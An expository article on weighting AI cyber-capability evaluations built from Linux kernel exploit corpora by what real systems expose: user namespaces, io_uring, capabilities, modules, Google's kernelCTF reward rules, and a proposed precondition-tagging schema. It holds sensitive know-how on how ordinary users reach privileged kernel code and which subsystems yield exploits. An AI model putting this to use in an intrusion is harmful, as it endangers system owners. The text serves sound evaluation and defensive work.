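# Weighting AI results on Linux kernel exploit corpora by what real systems expose

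## Kernel exploits, the settings they depend on, and their use in testing AI

The Linux kernel is the central program of the Linux operating system, and every other program depends on it for memory, files and network access. AI developers and academic researchers use flaws in the kernel to measure how well AI models can attack computers. They start with an exploit corpus, a collection of known vulnerabilities, often with working exploits. They then have a model work on each entry in a test machine and count the successes.

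It is hard to generalize from that count to machines outside the test. The same exploit can give an attacker full control of one Linux system and fail on another because a setting there blocks access to the bug. A model that solves half of a corpus on a permissive test machine might threaten most Linux systems or only a few. Weighting the results by what real systems expose means recording what each exploit needs from a system, finding out how many real systems provide it, and scoring the model accordingly.

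Two flaws made public on 7 May 2026 under the name Dirty Frag show how much exposure can differ between Linux distributions. According to Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, one affects the code for ESP, a protocol for encrypted network traffic, and the other affects the code for RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system called AFS. The exploit for the ESP flaw needs an ordinary user to create a namespace (explained below), and Ubuntu blocks that step, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The exploit for the RxRPC flaw doesn't require that step, but it does need a piece of kernel code called the rxrpc module. Ubuntu loads that module by default, while the default build of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 does not include it. The result of testing only one of these exploits on only one of these systems would reflect the choice of distribution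 as much as the attacker's skill.

Other exploits work on many more systems. Researchers at the security firm Theori reported that a single unmodified script for Copy Fail, another kernel flaw from spring 2026, worked on every distribution they tested, according to iTnews' *'Copy Fail' Linux privesc bug lay dormant in kernel since 2017*. Even this exploit depends on a module, algif_aead. Theori advised organisations that could not patch at once to block the module, which it expected to have no noticeable effect on most systems. Counting solved entries gives an exploit like this the same weight as the Dirty Frag ESP exploit.

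### Where the attacker starts

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the kernel's job as sharing a machine's hardware among several local users while letting them keep their data and communications private from one another. Programs ask the kernel for services, such as opening a file or sending a packet, through system calls. Because the kernel runs with complete control of the machine, a flaw in it can undo every separation it maintains.

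A local privilege escalation is an attack that uses such a flaw to turn an ordinary account into root, the administrator account with full control of the system. A container escape uses a similar flaw to break out of a container, which is a group of processes that the kernel isolates so that they seem to have a machine to themselves. Escape is possible because all the containers on a host share the host's kernel. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which someone with local access inside a container could become root on the host. In its advice on Copy Fail, UCLA warned that on shared infrastructure an automated software-building job can take over the machine that runs it, and one customer's compromised container can endanger the others.

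The bugs in these corpora are local, meaning that an attacker reaches them through system calls, which only a program already running on the machine can make. The attacker first needs a foothold, such as a stolen password, a compromised web application, or a legitimate account on a shared server. Red Hat rated the RxRPC flaw Important rather than Critical for this reason. An AI model that succeeds in such a test has shown that it can carry out the later stage of an intrusion, but the test doesn't measure whether it could have gained access to the machine.

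### The settings that open and close kernel code

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate rights called capabilities, which the Linux man-pages list in *capabilities(7)*. The term "Linux capability" distinguishes them from the capabilities of an AI model. CAP_NET_ADMIN allows a process to configure network interfaces, routing and the firewall. CAP_SYS_MODULE allows it to load and unload kernel modules. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that *capabilities(7)* describes it as plausibly "the new root". Much kernel code first checks for one of these rights and rejects callers that lack it, so those callers cannot reach a bug behind the check, however serious it is.

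A kernel module is a part of the kernel that a distributor can compile in, supply as a separate file for the kernel to load on demand, or leave out. A system without the module is not exposed to bugs in its code. Many recent bugs depend on a module being present. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists the privilege-escalation flaws of 2026 with the part of the kernel that each one affects. Those parts include algif_aead, esp4, esp6, rxrpc and rds, which are modules that only some systems have.

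io_uring is an interface for fast input and output. It lets a program queue many requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, which saves the cost of a separate system call for each. It also gives ordinary programs access to a large body of fairly new kernel code, and the Ubuntu bug report Launchpad's *allow io_uring to be disabled in runtime* describes it as an important vector for local privilege escalation in recent years. Moyer (2023), in *io_uring*, a change to the kernel, added a system-wide switch with three values. At 0, the default, any process may create an io_uring instance. At 1, only privileged processes and members of a designated group may do so, and at 2 nobody may. Even so small a setting needs care in the recording, since Google's *io_uring*, the equivalent change in the company's Container-Optimized OS, describes value 1 as admitting only processes that hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN,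 with no exception for a group. The same number can mean slightly different things on two kernels.

Seccomp is a filter that stops a process from making specified system calls. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that the kernel offers every program many system calls that most programs never use, and that reducing the number available to a program exposes less of the kernel to it. The filter applies only to a process and its descendants, so two attackers on the same server, one inside a filtered container and the other in an ordinary login session, may be able to reach quite different parts of the kernel.

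### How a user namespace widens an ordinary user's reach

The setting that matters most often for kernel exploits is whether ordinary users can create user namespaces. A user namespace is a kernel feature that gives an ordinary user administrator-like rights inside an isolated context. Developers introduced it for uses such as sandboxes and container tools that run without root.

When an ordinary user tries to change the firewall rules, the kernel checks for the CAP_NET_ADMIN capability, does not find it, and refuses before running the code that processes new rules. The same user can reach that code by first creating a user namespace, which, according to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, has required no special right since Linux 3.8. The process that enters the new namespace has every Linux capability there, but none in the namespace it left. It then creates a network namespace, a private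 set of network interfaces and rules, and the kernel records the new user namespace as its owner. When the process tries to set firewall rules for this private network, the kernel checks for CAP_NET_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns it, finds it, and runs the code.

The namespace gives the user no authority over the host's real network, but it lets any local user trigger kernel bugs that previously only administrators could trigger. The code that handles the user's request also serves the real administrator, and it runs in the one kernel that everybody on the machine shares, so a memory error in it can damage the whole system.

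Some doors stay shut. Linux man-pages lists setting the system clock, loading a kernel module and creating a device among the operations that still require privileges in the initial namespace, the one in which the system starts. Mounting a filesystem from a disk is another. So an exploit that needs CAP_NET_ADMIN may be open to anyone who can create a user namespace, while one that needs to mount a disk image is not. (The bar on modules applies to loading them by explicit command. The kernel can still fetch certain modules by itself when a program first asks for the protocol that they implement.)

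Distributors have reacted in different ways. Ubuntu began using AppArmor, an access-control system, to restrict the feature for unprivileged users in versions 23.10 and 24.04 LTS. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that attackers had repeatedly used the feature to exploit kernel vulnerabilities. Older releases came without the restriction, so even "Ubuntu" is too coarse a label for a measurement.

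### Present, reachable, exploitable

A pass mark on an exploitation task merges three facts that a careful evaluator would want to keep apart.

The system has to run a kernel version that contains the bug and lacks the fix. For the known bugs in a corpus, this depends mostly on how quickly people patch, and they are often slow. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that recreate kernel bugs from their patches, cites earlier measurements in which security fixes often took dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to pass from the main kernel to the distributions.

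The bug also has to be reachable, which means that an attacker with stated starting rights can make the system in question run the vulnerable code. User namespaces, Linux capabilities, io_uring, modules and seccomp all affect this. A precondition of an exploit is anything that a system must allow or contain before the exploit can run against it. It is more practical to count a missing module under reachability, although one could argue that a machine without rxrpc hardly "has" the RxRPC bug at all. Red Hat notes that its kernel source package for versions 9 and 10 includes rxrpc in the build configuration, although the company ships no binary package with the module. A check of source code or version numbers could therefore report a bug that nobody on the machine can trigger.

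Finally, the attacker has to be able to exploit the bug once the vulnerable code runs, and mitigations make this harder. The best known, KASLR, places the kernel at a random memory address when the machine starts, so an attacker whose exploit depends on the location of some piece of the kernel must first find it. KASLR has no effect on reachability, because the vulnerable code runs the same way at any address. The term "hardened target" is ambiguous because a hardened system may restrict the kernel code an attacker can reach, add mitigations against exploitation, or do both. The two kinds of hardening call for different evidence.

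Failures are ambiguous in the same way as passes. If a model fails to exploit an io_uring bug on a machine with io_uring switched off, the evaluator learns nothing about the model, because no attacker could have succeeded by that route. A failure on a machine where the code was reachable and KASLR was on is at least weak evidence about the model's skill.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu and colleagues counted a case as solved when the agent's program crashed the kernel, and for the main runs they checked by hand that the crash came from the right bug. Such a crash shows that the bug is present and reachable on the test machine, but not whether the agent could have gone on to gain root. They built their kernels with the configuration of syzbot, an automated service that hunts for kernel bugs, because it covers many subsystems, and they switched on KASAN, a debugging tool that reports memory errors immediately.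 These choices are reasonable for a study of bug reproduction, but they make the test kernel a poor stand-in for a production server, where administrators have no reason to run KASAN and much of the code in those subsystems may be missing or closed off.

### Who granted the attacker's rights

Reachability depends on the rights an attacker starts with. The kernel's developers have set some boundaries for those rights in a threat-model document, which Willy Tarreau wrote in May 2026 and Linus Torvalds merged into the kernel within days. In *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026), Tarreau said he wrote it because automated tools had increased the number of security reports, most of them about ordinary bugs.

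The Linux kernel documentation is based on the premise that users always act under the authority of an administrator, who can grant or deny permissions and delegate some of their own powers, for instance as Linux capabilities. A user who holds CAP_NET_ADMIN and reconfigures the network has therefore breached nothing. Such reports fall under the documentation's category "excess of initial privileges". This exclusion applies only if the user crosses no further boundary. Someone who starts with CAP_NET_ADMIN alone and gains all of root's powers has crossed one, so a corpus can properly include the exploit.

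When the Linux kernel is built with user namespaces, its default policy lets unprivileged users create their own and hold every Linux capability inside them. An exploit that "needs CAP_NET_ADMIN" may therefore need the capability only in a namespace that any user can create, in which case the attacker needs no special privileges to start. Or it may need the capability in the initial namespace, in which case an administrator must already have granted it. If an evaluator records only the capability's name, the entry doesn't distinguish these cases and omits most of what it could show about real exposure.

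The developers also don't count settings that explicitly increase exposure as kernel vulnerabilities, or outdated kernels, which they leave to administrators to update. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for fixing bugs, but it doesn't measure danger. A server whose administrator has loosened a setting or skipped a year of updates is still open to attack, so an estimate of exposure has to count it. The kernel's own defaults don't represent the settings of real systems either, because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, distributions have their own threat models and ship their own presets.

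The kernel developers make the distinction that a measurement needs between reachable flaws and defences. If someone defeats address randomisation but there is no demonstrable path to an exploit, the developers call this a weakness. They reserve "vulnerability" for bugs that break one of the kernel's promised protections.

### kernelCTF and the use of its bugs in AI tests

Much of the material for AI tests on the kernel comes from kernelCTF, a bounty programme in which Google pays for working exploits against Linux kernels that it hosts. Entrants break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. To collect the reward, they must publish the exploit and explain how it works, including which namespaces it uses and why, and whether it needs the kernel's randomised address supplied separately. Google's suggested attack scenario for the report form is "unprivileged user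 can get root", so the attacker starts with an ordinary local account.

Pu and colleagues chose this source partly because every bug in it has a proven exploit, whereas general lists of vulnerabilities include many that nobody has shown how to trigger. It also has public write-ups and source code that evaluators can check an agent's work against. The cases run from 2023 to 2025, before and after the training cutoff of their models, so a researcher can look for signs that a model is recalling a published exploit. The kernels are also available for download, but the researchers kept 100 of the 116 cases because they required a fix in the main kernel source and a vulnerable kernel that would start in their test machine.

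Despite these advantages, the collection is not a sample of what attackers meet on real systems. The raw success rate, solved entries divided by all entries in the test environment as built, is a fair first measure of a model's skill when it can reach the vulnerable code. But a security team or a government more often wants to know how many machines the model could take over once it had a foothold, and here the raw rate can mislead badly. Suppose a model solves five of the ten exploits in a corpus, and four of those five need unprivileged user namespaces. On a system that forbids these namespaces but meets every other precondition, only one solved exploit can still run. The raw rate is 50 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the corpus is both solved and usable on that system.

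To weight results on a real corpus this way, an evaluator needs a record of each exploit's preconditions, a description of the systems in use, and an estimate of how common each kind of system is. Bounty records, distributors' documentation and security bulletins contain some of this information. As of October 2026, no published AI evaluation appears to have combined it into a single score.

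## How Google's bounty rules shape the corpus

Most of the kernelCTF exploits in AI tests exist because someone expected Google to pay for them. Google's payment terms have therefore influenced which parts of the kernel the corpus covers and how often its exploits need special access. Those terms carry over into the AI tests. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, uses the kernel image and build configuration that Google provided for each submission. It also includes bugs reported by syzbot, which don't depend on bounties, but runs them with the same supporting files as the kernelCTF tasks.

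### Three targets with different openings

Google hosts three kinds of target, and they expose different parts of the kernel to an entrant.

The LTS target runs the newest long-term-support kernel, from a release line that developers fix for years. Google builds it with the configuration of Container-Optimized OS (COS), its operating system for running containers, but turns io_uring off. From version 6.6 it also turns off nftables, the kernel's current system for firewall rules. A new version replaces the old one every two to four weeks on average.

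The mitigation target carries experimental defences that Google wants researchers to attack. An exploit qualifies only if it clearly defeats those defences, so exploiting a type of bug they were never meant to stop earns nothing there. Google deliberately updates this kernel far less often, because an old kernel still contains many bugs that developers have fixed elsewhere.

The COS target follows the live COS configuration, which Google also uses to run customers' containers in its Kubernetes service. This configuration enables both io_uring and nftables.

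The table sets out the terms in Google's rules that bear on preconditions, with the 2022 price for the mitigation target.

| Target | io_uring | nftables | Payment in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | off | off from version 6.6 | 21,337 base, plus 20,000 if the exploit works without unprivileged user namespaces |
| Mitigation | set in the published kernel configuration | set in the published kernel configuration | 21,000 for defeating the defences, as announced in 2022 |
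| COS | on | on | 21,000 if the exploit uses neither user namespaces nor io_uring, 10,500 if it uses either |

Two further bonuses apply to the LTS target but not to COS. One adds 20,000 dollars for a 0-day, a bug that was neither patched nor publicly disclosed when the researcher submitted it. (A 1-day is a bug that is already public or patched.) The other adds 10,000 dollars for an exploit that succeeds in at least 90 per cent of runs without Google supplying the kernel's randomised address. The maximum reward for an LTS exploit, including both bonuses, is 71,337 dollars.

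The LTS bonus depends on one precondition, the user namespace. The COS price combines two, so readers can't tell from a payment of 10,500 dollars whether the exploit used a user namespace, io_uring or both. Neither amount depends on whether the exploit needs a particular kernel module, although a module can determine which distributions are exposed, as in the earlier Dirty Frag case.

The shared configuration also excludes some bugs. If COS omits a piece of kernel code, nobody can earn a reward for a bug in that code on the LTS or COS target, even if many desktops or university servers load it. This lowers the share of entries that depend on unusual modules. A corpus built from distributors' security bulletins would probably contain more such entries.

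### Dating the rules

A copy of the rules from April 2026 still describes the LTS kernel as "currently 6.1, soon 6.6" and the COS versions as 97 and 105, soon to be 105 and 109. Both changes had happened by 2025. *CVE-2025-38001 PoC*, a page for a published exploit, lists the targets as LTS 6.6.90, COS 105 and COS 109. So the wording is older than the copy, and prices may have changed as well.

One large payment suggests that the main prices still applied in 2025. *An RbTree Family Drama*, a 2025 talk at the Hexacon security conference, describes how researchers exploited a 0-day in the kernel's network scheduler on every baseline kernelCTF target and then on the hardened mitigation target, earning about $82,000. Under the listed terms, a reliable 0-day that uses a user namespace earns $51,337 on LTS and $10,500 on COS. The mitigation target adds $21,000, for a total of $82,837. The match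 doesn't prove that each price was unchanged, but it makes it unlikely that several had changed.

The removal of nftables is harder to date. OtterSec's *OtterRoot* (2024) describes an exploit that worked on the LTS target and used a bug in netfilter, the packet-filtering framework that includes nftables. The exploit followed a search that began in late March 2024, so entrants could apparently still attack nftables that spring. They lost that option on version 6.6 at some point before the 2025 exploit. Google announces major changes on its security blog, but for smaller ones it only edits the rules page and posts to a chat channel. To find out what an entrant was allowed to attack on a given day, an evaluator needs the configuration Google publishes for that exact target more than the current rules.

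An earlier Google offer based rewards on novelty, and an exploit that needed a user namespace could earn as much as one that did not. Vela (2021), in *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs*, announced 31,337 dollars for exploiting a patched vulnerability in Google's test environment and 50,337 dollars for an unpatched one or a new technique. The offer was to run from November 2021 to the end of January 2022.

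In February 2022 Google raised the maximum reward to $91,337 for a limited period. That August it extended the higher amounts indefinitely and added new targets (Google, 2022). According to Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit*, it offered an extra $21,000 for compromising the latest kernel and another $21,000 for defeating its experimental defences, which brought the maximum to $133,337. These additions drew researchers towards current kernels and defences against exploitation.

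All of this took place under kCTF, a programme built around Google's container service. According to Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*, kCTF stopped accepting Linux kernel bugs on 14 June 2023. kernelCTF then took over those bugs, with its own reward structure but the same maximum reward. Valid submissions from before 8 September 2023 receive the 10,000-dollar bonus without the reliability test required of later ones, so an early entry with the bonus may be less reliable than a later one.

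### What Google found in 42 submissions

Google created kernelCTF after reviewing the exploits it had already bought. Koczka (2023) reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that 60 per cent of submissions over the preceding year had exploited io_uring. Of the 1.8 million dollars Google had paid since the programme began, about 1 million was for io_uring exploits. Every submission that defeated Google's experimental defences used an io_uring vulnerability.

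An AI evaluation built from those submissions would have mostly tested io_uring exploitation. On systems with io_uring switched off, most of that year's entries would have been unreachable, whatever the model's skill. Switching off io_uring is a different kind of hardening from Google's defences, and it would have stopped every exploit that defeated them.

Koczka gave the 60 per cent for the past year but used 42 for all the exploits received so far. Sixty per cent of 42 is about 25, but the number of io_uring exploits could be lower if some of the 42 arrived earlier.

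In response, Google restricted io_uring in several of its products and said it would start asking researchers to publish their code. The figures come from a programme that ended in June 2023. Google has since removed io_uring from the LTS target and pays half the usual reward for exploits that use it on the COS target, so the share of today's corpus that depends on io_uring may no longer be 60 per cent.

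The review's text contains no figure for user namespaces. However, *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction* (Johansen, 2023), an edit to AppArmor's documentation, links to the review and states that 44 per cent of the exploits in Google's report required unprivileged user namespaces. That can't be a share of all 42 exploits, because 18 of 42 is 43 per cent and 19 of 42 is 45. Johansen may have counted some of the entries in the public spreadsheet that the review links to. Until somebody reproduces the count, 44 per cent is a plausible estimate for the period before kernelCTF but a poor basis for a weighting.

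Later accounts describe typical exploits without counting them. *More Bang for Your Bug*, a 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference talk about the programme, describes a typical exploit that starts by creating a new namespace to reach the vulnerable code. As of October 2026, no later breakdown with counts by subsystem or by use of user namespaces appears to be public. An evaluator would have to compile one from the individual entries before weighting any result.

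### Why entrants return to the same code

Researchers look for bugs where others have recently been paid for finding them. In *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, h0mbre describes reading past entries partly to learn which subsystems were producing the most bugs. Many recent ones had come from net/sched, the code that schedules outgoing network traffic, so h0mbre began reading patches there. OtterSec's researcher likewise watched changes in "hotspots for exploitable bugs", partly with a kernelCTF submission in mind.

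u1f383 (2025), in *from zero to emo my journey of many failures in kernelCTF*, wrote that many of the vulnerabilities exploited since the end of 2024 came from net/sched and often followed similar patterns. While reproducing one known bug for practice, u1f383 came across two new ones in the course of the work, and other entrants exploited both first.

These accounts suggest that entrants concentrated on io_uring until 2023, used netfilter in 2024 and turned to net/sched from the end of that year. Google's closures may have caused part of this shift, since each one removed a productive subsystem from the target with the highest base reward. But the evidence is thin, because Google's count supports only the first step and the later ones rest on a few participants' impressions.

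If the sequence is right, it changed what access the exploits in the corpus need as well as which subsystems they target. By default any process can use io_uring, so many io_uring exploits need no user namespace. Exploits for netfilter bugs such as CVE-2022-25636, one of Johansen's examples, often do need one, because adding firewall rules requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. Changing how the kernel schedules traffic, which net/sched handles, normally requires the same capability. Closing io_uring on the LTS target would therefore have reduced the share of exploits that need io_uring and increased the share that need user namespaces. Closing nftables should have reduced the need for user namespaces, but much of that reduction would have disappeared if entrants moved to net/sched.

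The clustering also makes a corpus less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 12 of 40 entries are net/sched bugs with a common pattern. A model that has learned the pattern may solve most of the 12, which would raise its raw success rate by as much as 30 percentage points. A system that forbids unprivileged user namespaces would probably block all 12. Statistically, these entries behave more like a few observations than like 12, so an error margin that treats all 40 tasks as independent would be too narrow.

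### What the eligibility rules leave out

On the LTS target, Google pays only for the first submission against each kernel version. A new version comes out every two to four weeks, so roughly 13 to 26 such rewards are available a year. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference talk, every kernel version in the programme has a public privilege-escalation exploit, which suggests that entrants claim nearly all of these rewards. The number of LTS entries therefore mostly reflects how often Google updates the target and is a bad measure of how many exploitable bugs the kernel has. A change in the yearly total needn't mean that the kernel's security changed.

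The race created by the rule favours code that entrants already know, even though the rule does not cover preconditions. Someone who has recently exploited a net/sched bug can start on the next one with a working example. An entrant who targets unfamiliar code may lose because the exploit took a week longer to write, even if the bug is reachable on far more systems. The race therefore probably raises the share of entries that need a user namespace, as long as the familiar subsystems are the ones that require CAP_NET_ADMIN.

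Google also pays only once for each vulnerability on each target. This keeps the corpus from filling with near copies of exploits for well-known bugs, which is useful for testing. But each entry records what the first successful exploit needed, and another exploit for the same bug may need less. For example, the winner may have used a user namespace for convenience, and a second researcher may later find a way to do without it. The second exploit would earn nothing on that target unless it qualified for the separate reward for novel techniques, so it may never be written. Some entries will then make a bug appear more dependent on user namespaces than it is.

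The limit applies separately to LTS, mitigation and COS, so one vulnerability can earn three rewards, possibly for three different people. An evaluator who counts submissions can therefore count the same bug three times. Counting vulnerabilities avoids this, but the evaluator then has to choose which exploit to use when a vulnerability has several. That choice can affect the preconditions, because a COS exploit may rely on io_uring, while an LTS exploit for the same vulnerability cannot.

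The old mitigation kernel affects the corpus differently. A bug that disappeared from the LTS target within weeks can remain usable on the mitigation kernel for much longer, so entrants have many known vulnerabilities to choose from. They will naturally choose bugs that help them defeat the defences. In the period that Koczka reviewed, all the bugs they exploited successfully involved io_uring, so the mitigation entries raised the share of exploits that needed it. There is no comparable count for the present mitigation kernel, and its entries could lower that share instead. In any case, they are a poor guide to exposure on maintained systems, whose administrators have installed many of the fixes that this kernel lacks.

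Some exploits never reach Google. A bug loses its 0-day status if the finder has already reported the details to certain outside parties, such as the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Private buyers may also offer more for an exploit that runs on almost any Linux system than for one that depends on a permissive setting. If so, the corpus is missing some of the most widely usable exploits, and the share of entries that need special access is too high. This is a guess, since few prices in this market are public, but treating the corpus as a sample of attackers' tools is also a guess.

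### Does the bonus already correct the bias?

Google pays more for exploits that more systems are exposed to. The bonus for avoiding unprivileged user namespaces almost doubles the LTS base reward, from 21,337 to 41,337 dollars, and on COS an exploit that uses neither special interface earns twice as much as one that uses either. A researcher with two equally promising bugs therefore has a strong reason to work on the one that more systems expose. The bonus has probably brought in some exploits that would otherwise not exist.

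The bonus for avoiding user namespaces has less influence once a researcher has chosen a bug. The need for a namespace usually comes from the kernel code that contains the bug, as with netfilter bugs, which ordinary users can't reach directly. Extra work can remove the need only when the exploit uses the namespace for some secondary purpose, and another entrant may submit first while that work is being done. A reliable 0-day exploit on the LTS target earns 51,337 dollars with a user namespace and 71,337 without, so delaying to earn the bonus is worthwhile only if the researcher's chance of being first stays above 72 per cent of what it was. For a reliable 1-day exploit, the rewards are 31,337 and 51,337 dollars, and the threshold is 61 per cent. Both thresholds are demanding in a contest where u1f383 lost two bugs to faster entrants.

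If the payment for the 2025 network-scheduler exploit followed the terms above, a version without user namespaces would have earned another 20,000 dollars on LTS and 10,500 on COS. The researchers may well have had no way to write one. They still had good reason to submit the exploit they had, which earned 82,000 dollars even though many hardened systems would not let an attacker start it.

The published figures don't show whether the bonus has changed the mix of submissions. No reliable count of user-namespace use exists from before June 2023 to compare with a later one, and Google changed the available kernel code during the same period. Even a clear fall in the share of submissions that use user namespaces would be hard to attribute to the bonus, since the closure of nftables on the LTS target also tended to lower that share.

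Even a perfectly effective bonus would leave the corpus unweighted, because Google's payments affect the share of exploits that need a user namespace but not the share of machines that permit one. Suppose the bonus led to exactly half of all entries needing no user namespace. A company whose servers all permit user namespaces could be exposed to the whole corpus, if it met every other precondition and had installed none of the fixes. An otherwise identical company that forbids them would be exposed to half. The bonus is 20,000 dollars in both cases, and no single amount could make one corpus represent both companies.

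The programme's stated purpose is to make kernel vulnerabilities harder to exploit, so it makes sense for Google to pay for new techniques, attack experimental defences and close off code that has already produced many exploits. Google did not design the programme as a survey of Linux systems, but the user-namespace bonus has a modest use for measurement. The bonus depends on whether an LTS exploit works without unprivileged user namespaces, so somebody has to establish this for each one, and an evaluator can start looking for the answer in the submission's metadata file.

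## Recording what each exploit needs

To work out which systems an exploit would run on, an evaluator needs the exploit's requirements in a form that a program can compare with a system's settings. A precondition tag records one such requirement for one exploit in machine-readable form. Much of this information already exists for kernelCTF entries, but most of it is in prose written to explain an attack rather than to describe a system.

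### What a submission already contains

Google has each entrant publish a folder containing a metadata.json file, separate descriptions of the vulnerability and the exploit, and a directory of source code for each target. The programme's rules name only one field of metadata.json, requires_separate_kaslr_leak, which records whether the exploit needs to be given the kernel's address. This field is worth recording under exploitability rather than reachability. For the other fields, an evaluator should consult the schema in Google's security-research repository rather than a summary, because Google sometimes changes technical details of the submission process.

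The explanation of namespace use, which Google also requires, and the information about the vulnerability are both free text. Google asks for the commit (the recorded change to the source code) that introduced the bug, the commit that fixed it, the affected versions and the subsystem only "if possible", so some entries may lack these details.

Google's draft *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide* recommends adding a comment wherever an exploit pauses to let the kernel finish something. The comment has a fixed format and names the kernel function involved, so that Google can later automate that part of its work. The draft has no such comment for a capability, a module or a build option. The same format would suit these well, since the exploit's author could put the comment beside the first line of code that needs the capability, module or option.

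Google's older *Kernel Exploits Recipes Notebook* came closer to a set of tags. It summarises exploits from kCTF, the programme that preceded kernelCTF, and lists "ingredients" for each one. These include Linux capabilities, marked "(vuln)" where the need comes from the vulnerability. Of the exploits numbered 1 to 15, ten have a capability with that mark, three have a note that they need no capabilities, and one requires a user namespace. The remaining exploit has no line on the subject, so a reader can't tell whether that exploit needs nothing or nobody filled in the line.

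If the entrants obtained all those capabilities through user namespaces, as attackers with ordinary accounts normally would, 11 of the 15 exploits (73 per cent) depended on the feature. That is well above the 44 per cent that Johansen gave for Google's later review. The two figures needn't conflict, because the 15 exploits date from December 2021 to August 2022, and io_uring bugs, many of which need no namespace, dominated the following year's submissions.

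The target's configuration provides further tags without extra work. An exploit that captured the flag on an LTS target with io_uring turned off did not need io_uring, regardless of its write-up. The same reasoning applies outside Google's programme. *Linux Kernel*, a glossary by the training company Zero Day Engineering, describes a target with user namespaces disabled, and any exploit that succeeds there does not need them. Success on a permissive target is much less informative, because an exploit that ran on the COS target, for example, may have used io_uring, nftables, both or neither.

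### The fields of the record

A useful record contains enough detail to check whether a system's configuration meets the exploit's requirements. The fields below are a proposal based on requirements described in public write-ups, not an existing standard.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rights | The account, container or sandbox in which the attacker begins, with any rights already granted there | Ordinary login account |
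| User namespace | Whether the exploit creates one, and whether the bug or only the exploit needs it | Needed to reach the bug |
| io_uring | Whether the exploit uses it, and whether it contains the bug | Not needed |
| Linux capabilities | Each capability, and the namespace in which the kernel checks for it | CAP_NET_ADMIN in the namespace that owns the network |
| Modules | The code that must be present, and whether the kernel loads it on an ordinary user's request | SCTP, loads on request |
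| Build options and settings | Options that must be on and options that must be off | nftables on, zeroing of stack variables off |
| Kernel versions | The introducing and fixing commits, and the exact builds on which someone ran the exploit | Two commits and one build number |
| Architecture | The processor family | x86-64 |
| Evidence | The basis for each tag | Write-up, source code or rerun |

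Each tag needs three possible values: required, not required and unknown. Without "unknown", a requirement that a write-up doesn't mention would be recorded as "not required", making the exploit look more widely usable than anyone has shown.

The record of an exploit's starting rights should be more specific than "unprivileged". Google Project Zero's *from chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a bug in a little-used feature of UNIX sockets, which programs on one machine use to exchange data. Chrome didn't use the feature, but code running in its renderer sandbox, the restricted process that handles web pages, could call it. Chrome's developers then blocked it there. On a machine with the new Chrome and a kernel that was still vulnerable, an attacker inside the sandbox could no longer reach the bug, but someone with an ordinary login could. A tag of "no capabilities needed"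 would be correct for both attackers but wouldn't distinguish between them.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, administrators delegate permissions through system settings and file permissions as well as capabilities. Examples include membership of a group that may use io_uring and permission to open a particular device file. These permissions also belong under starting rights.

The version field is often wrong in public databases. *KernJC* (2024), which automated the building of vulnerable test systems, identified 128 kernel vulnerabilities with false version claims in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue. Commits are safer to record than version numbers because distributors copy individual fixes and features into older kernels.

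A distribution's name is even less reliable. Openwall (2026) lists systems affected by a bug in Open vSwitch, the kernel's software network switch, and reports that the kernel originally shipped with Fedora 41 rejects the request that triggers the bug. That kernel's 6.11 series never received the change that made the request acceptable. An ordinary update to version 6.17.10 makes the same Fedora release exploitable, so the label "Fedora 41: affected" would be correct only for systems with the update installed.

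An evaluator should record the processor architecture each exploit needs, which usually takes one word. *ExploitGym* draws its syzbot tasks only from reports for x86 and x86-64 processors, so a solved task from that set is no evidence about an Arm server, even one with identical settings.

### Needs of the bug and needs of the exploit

An exploit has to trigger the bug and then turn the resulting error into control of the system, and these two stages can have different preconditions. For example, Google's notebook lists a user namespace for an exploit of CVE-2022-2327, an io_uring bug, because the exploit needs one to create a particular kind of kernel object. The entry lacks the "(vuln)" mark that other entries use, so another exploit for the bug might not need a user namespace.

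The effect of disabling a kernel feature depends on whether the bug or only a particular exploit needs it. If the bug needs a user namespace, forbidding user namespaces blocks every exploit for that bug, at least for an attacker with no other way to get the necessary rights. If only one exploit needs it, the same restriction stops that exploit but leaves the bug reachable. An evaluator should therefore tag each entry's bug requirements and exploit requirements separately. Google makes this easier by asking exploit authors to separate the code that triggers the vulnerability from the code for later stages. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) similarly puts the exploit's extra requirements under a separate heading.

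A blog post that conflated the two led to a dispute in May 2026. It described an exploit for a bug in zcrx, an io_uring feature that receives network data without copying it. One of the exploit's later steps relied on CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and the post assumed that the attacker already held this capability, in a container configured to grant both it and CAP_NET_ADMIN. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, asked what the point was, since a local exploit is supposed to gain root and an attacker with CAP_SYS_ADMIN already has most of root's power. Hays, who had not written the post, suggested in a reply on the oss-security mailing list (*Re: CVE request*, 2026) that the benefit might be escape from a container with lax permissions.

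Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on a field the discussion left open, the attacker's starting position. The exploit as described doesn't work for an attacker with an ordinary account, who lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host and can't get it from a user namespace. An attacker in a container that grants both rights may be able to take over the host. The record should therefore give the container as the starting position and escape as the outcome. What the bug itself requires is a separate question, because someone might find a way to complete the attack without CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

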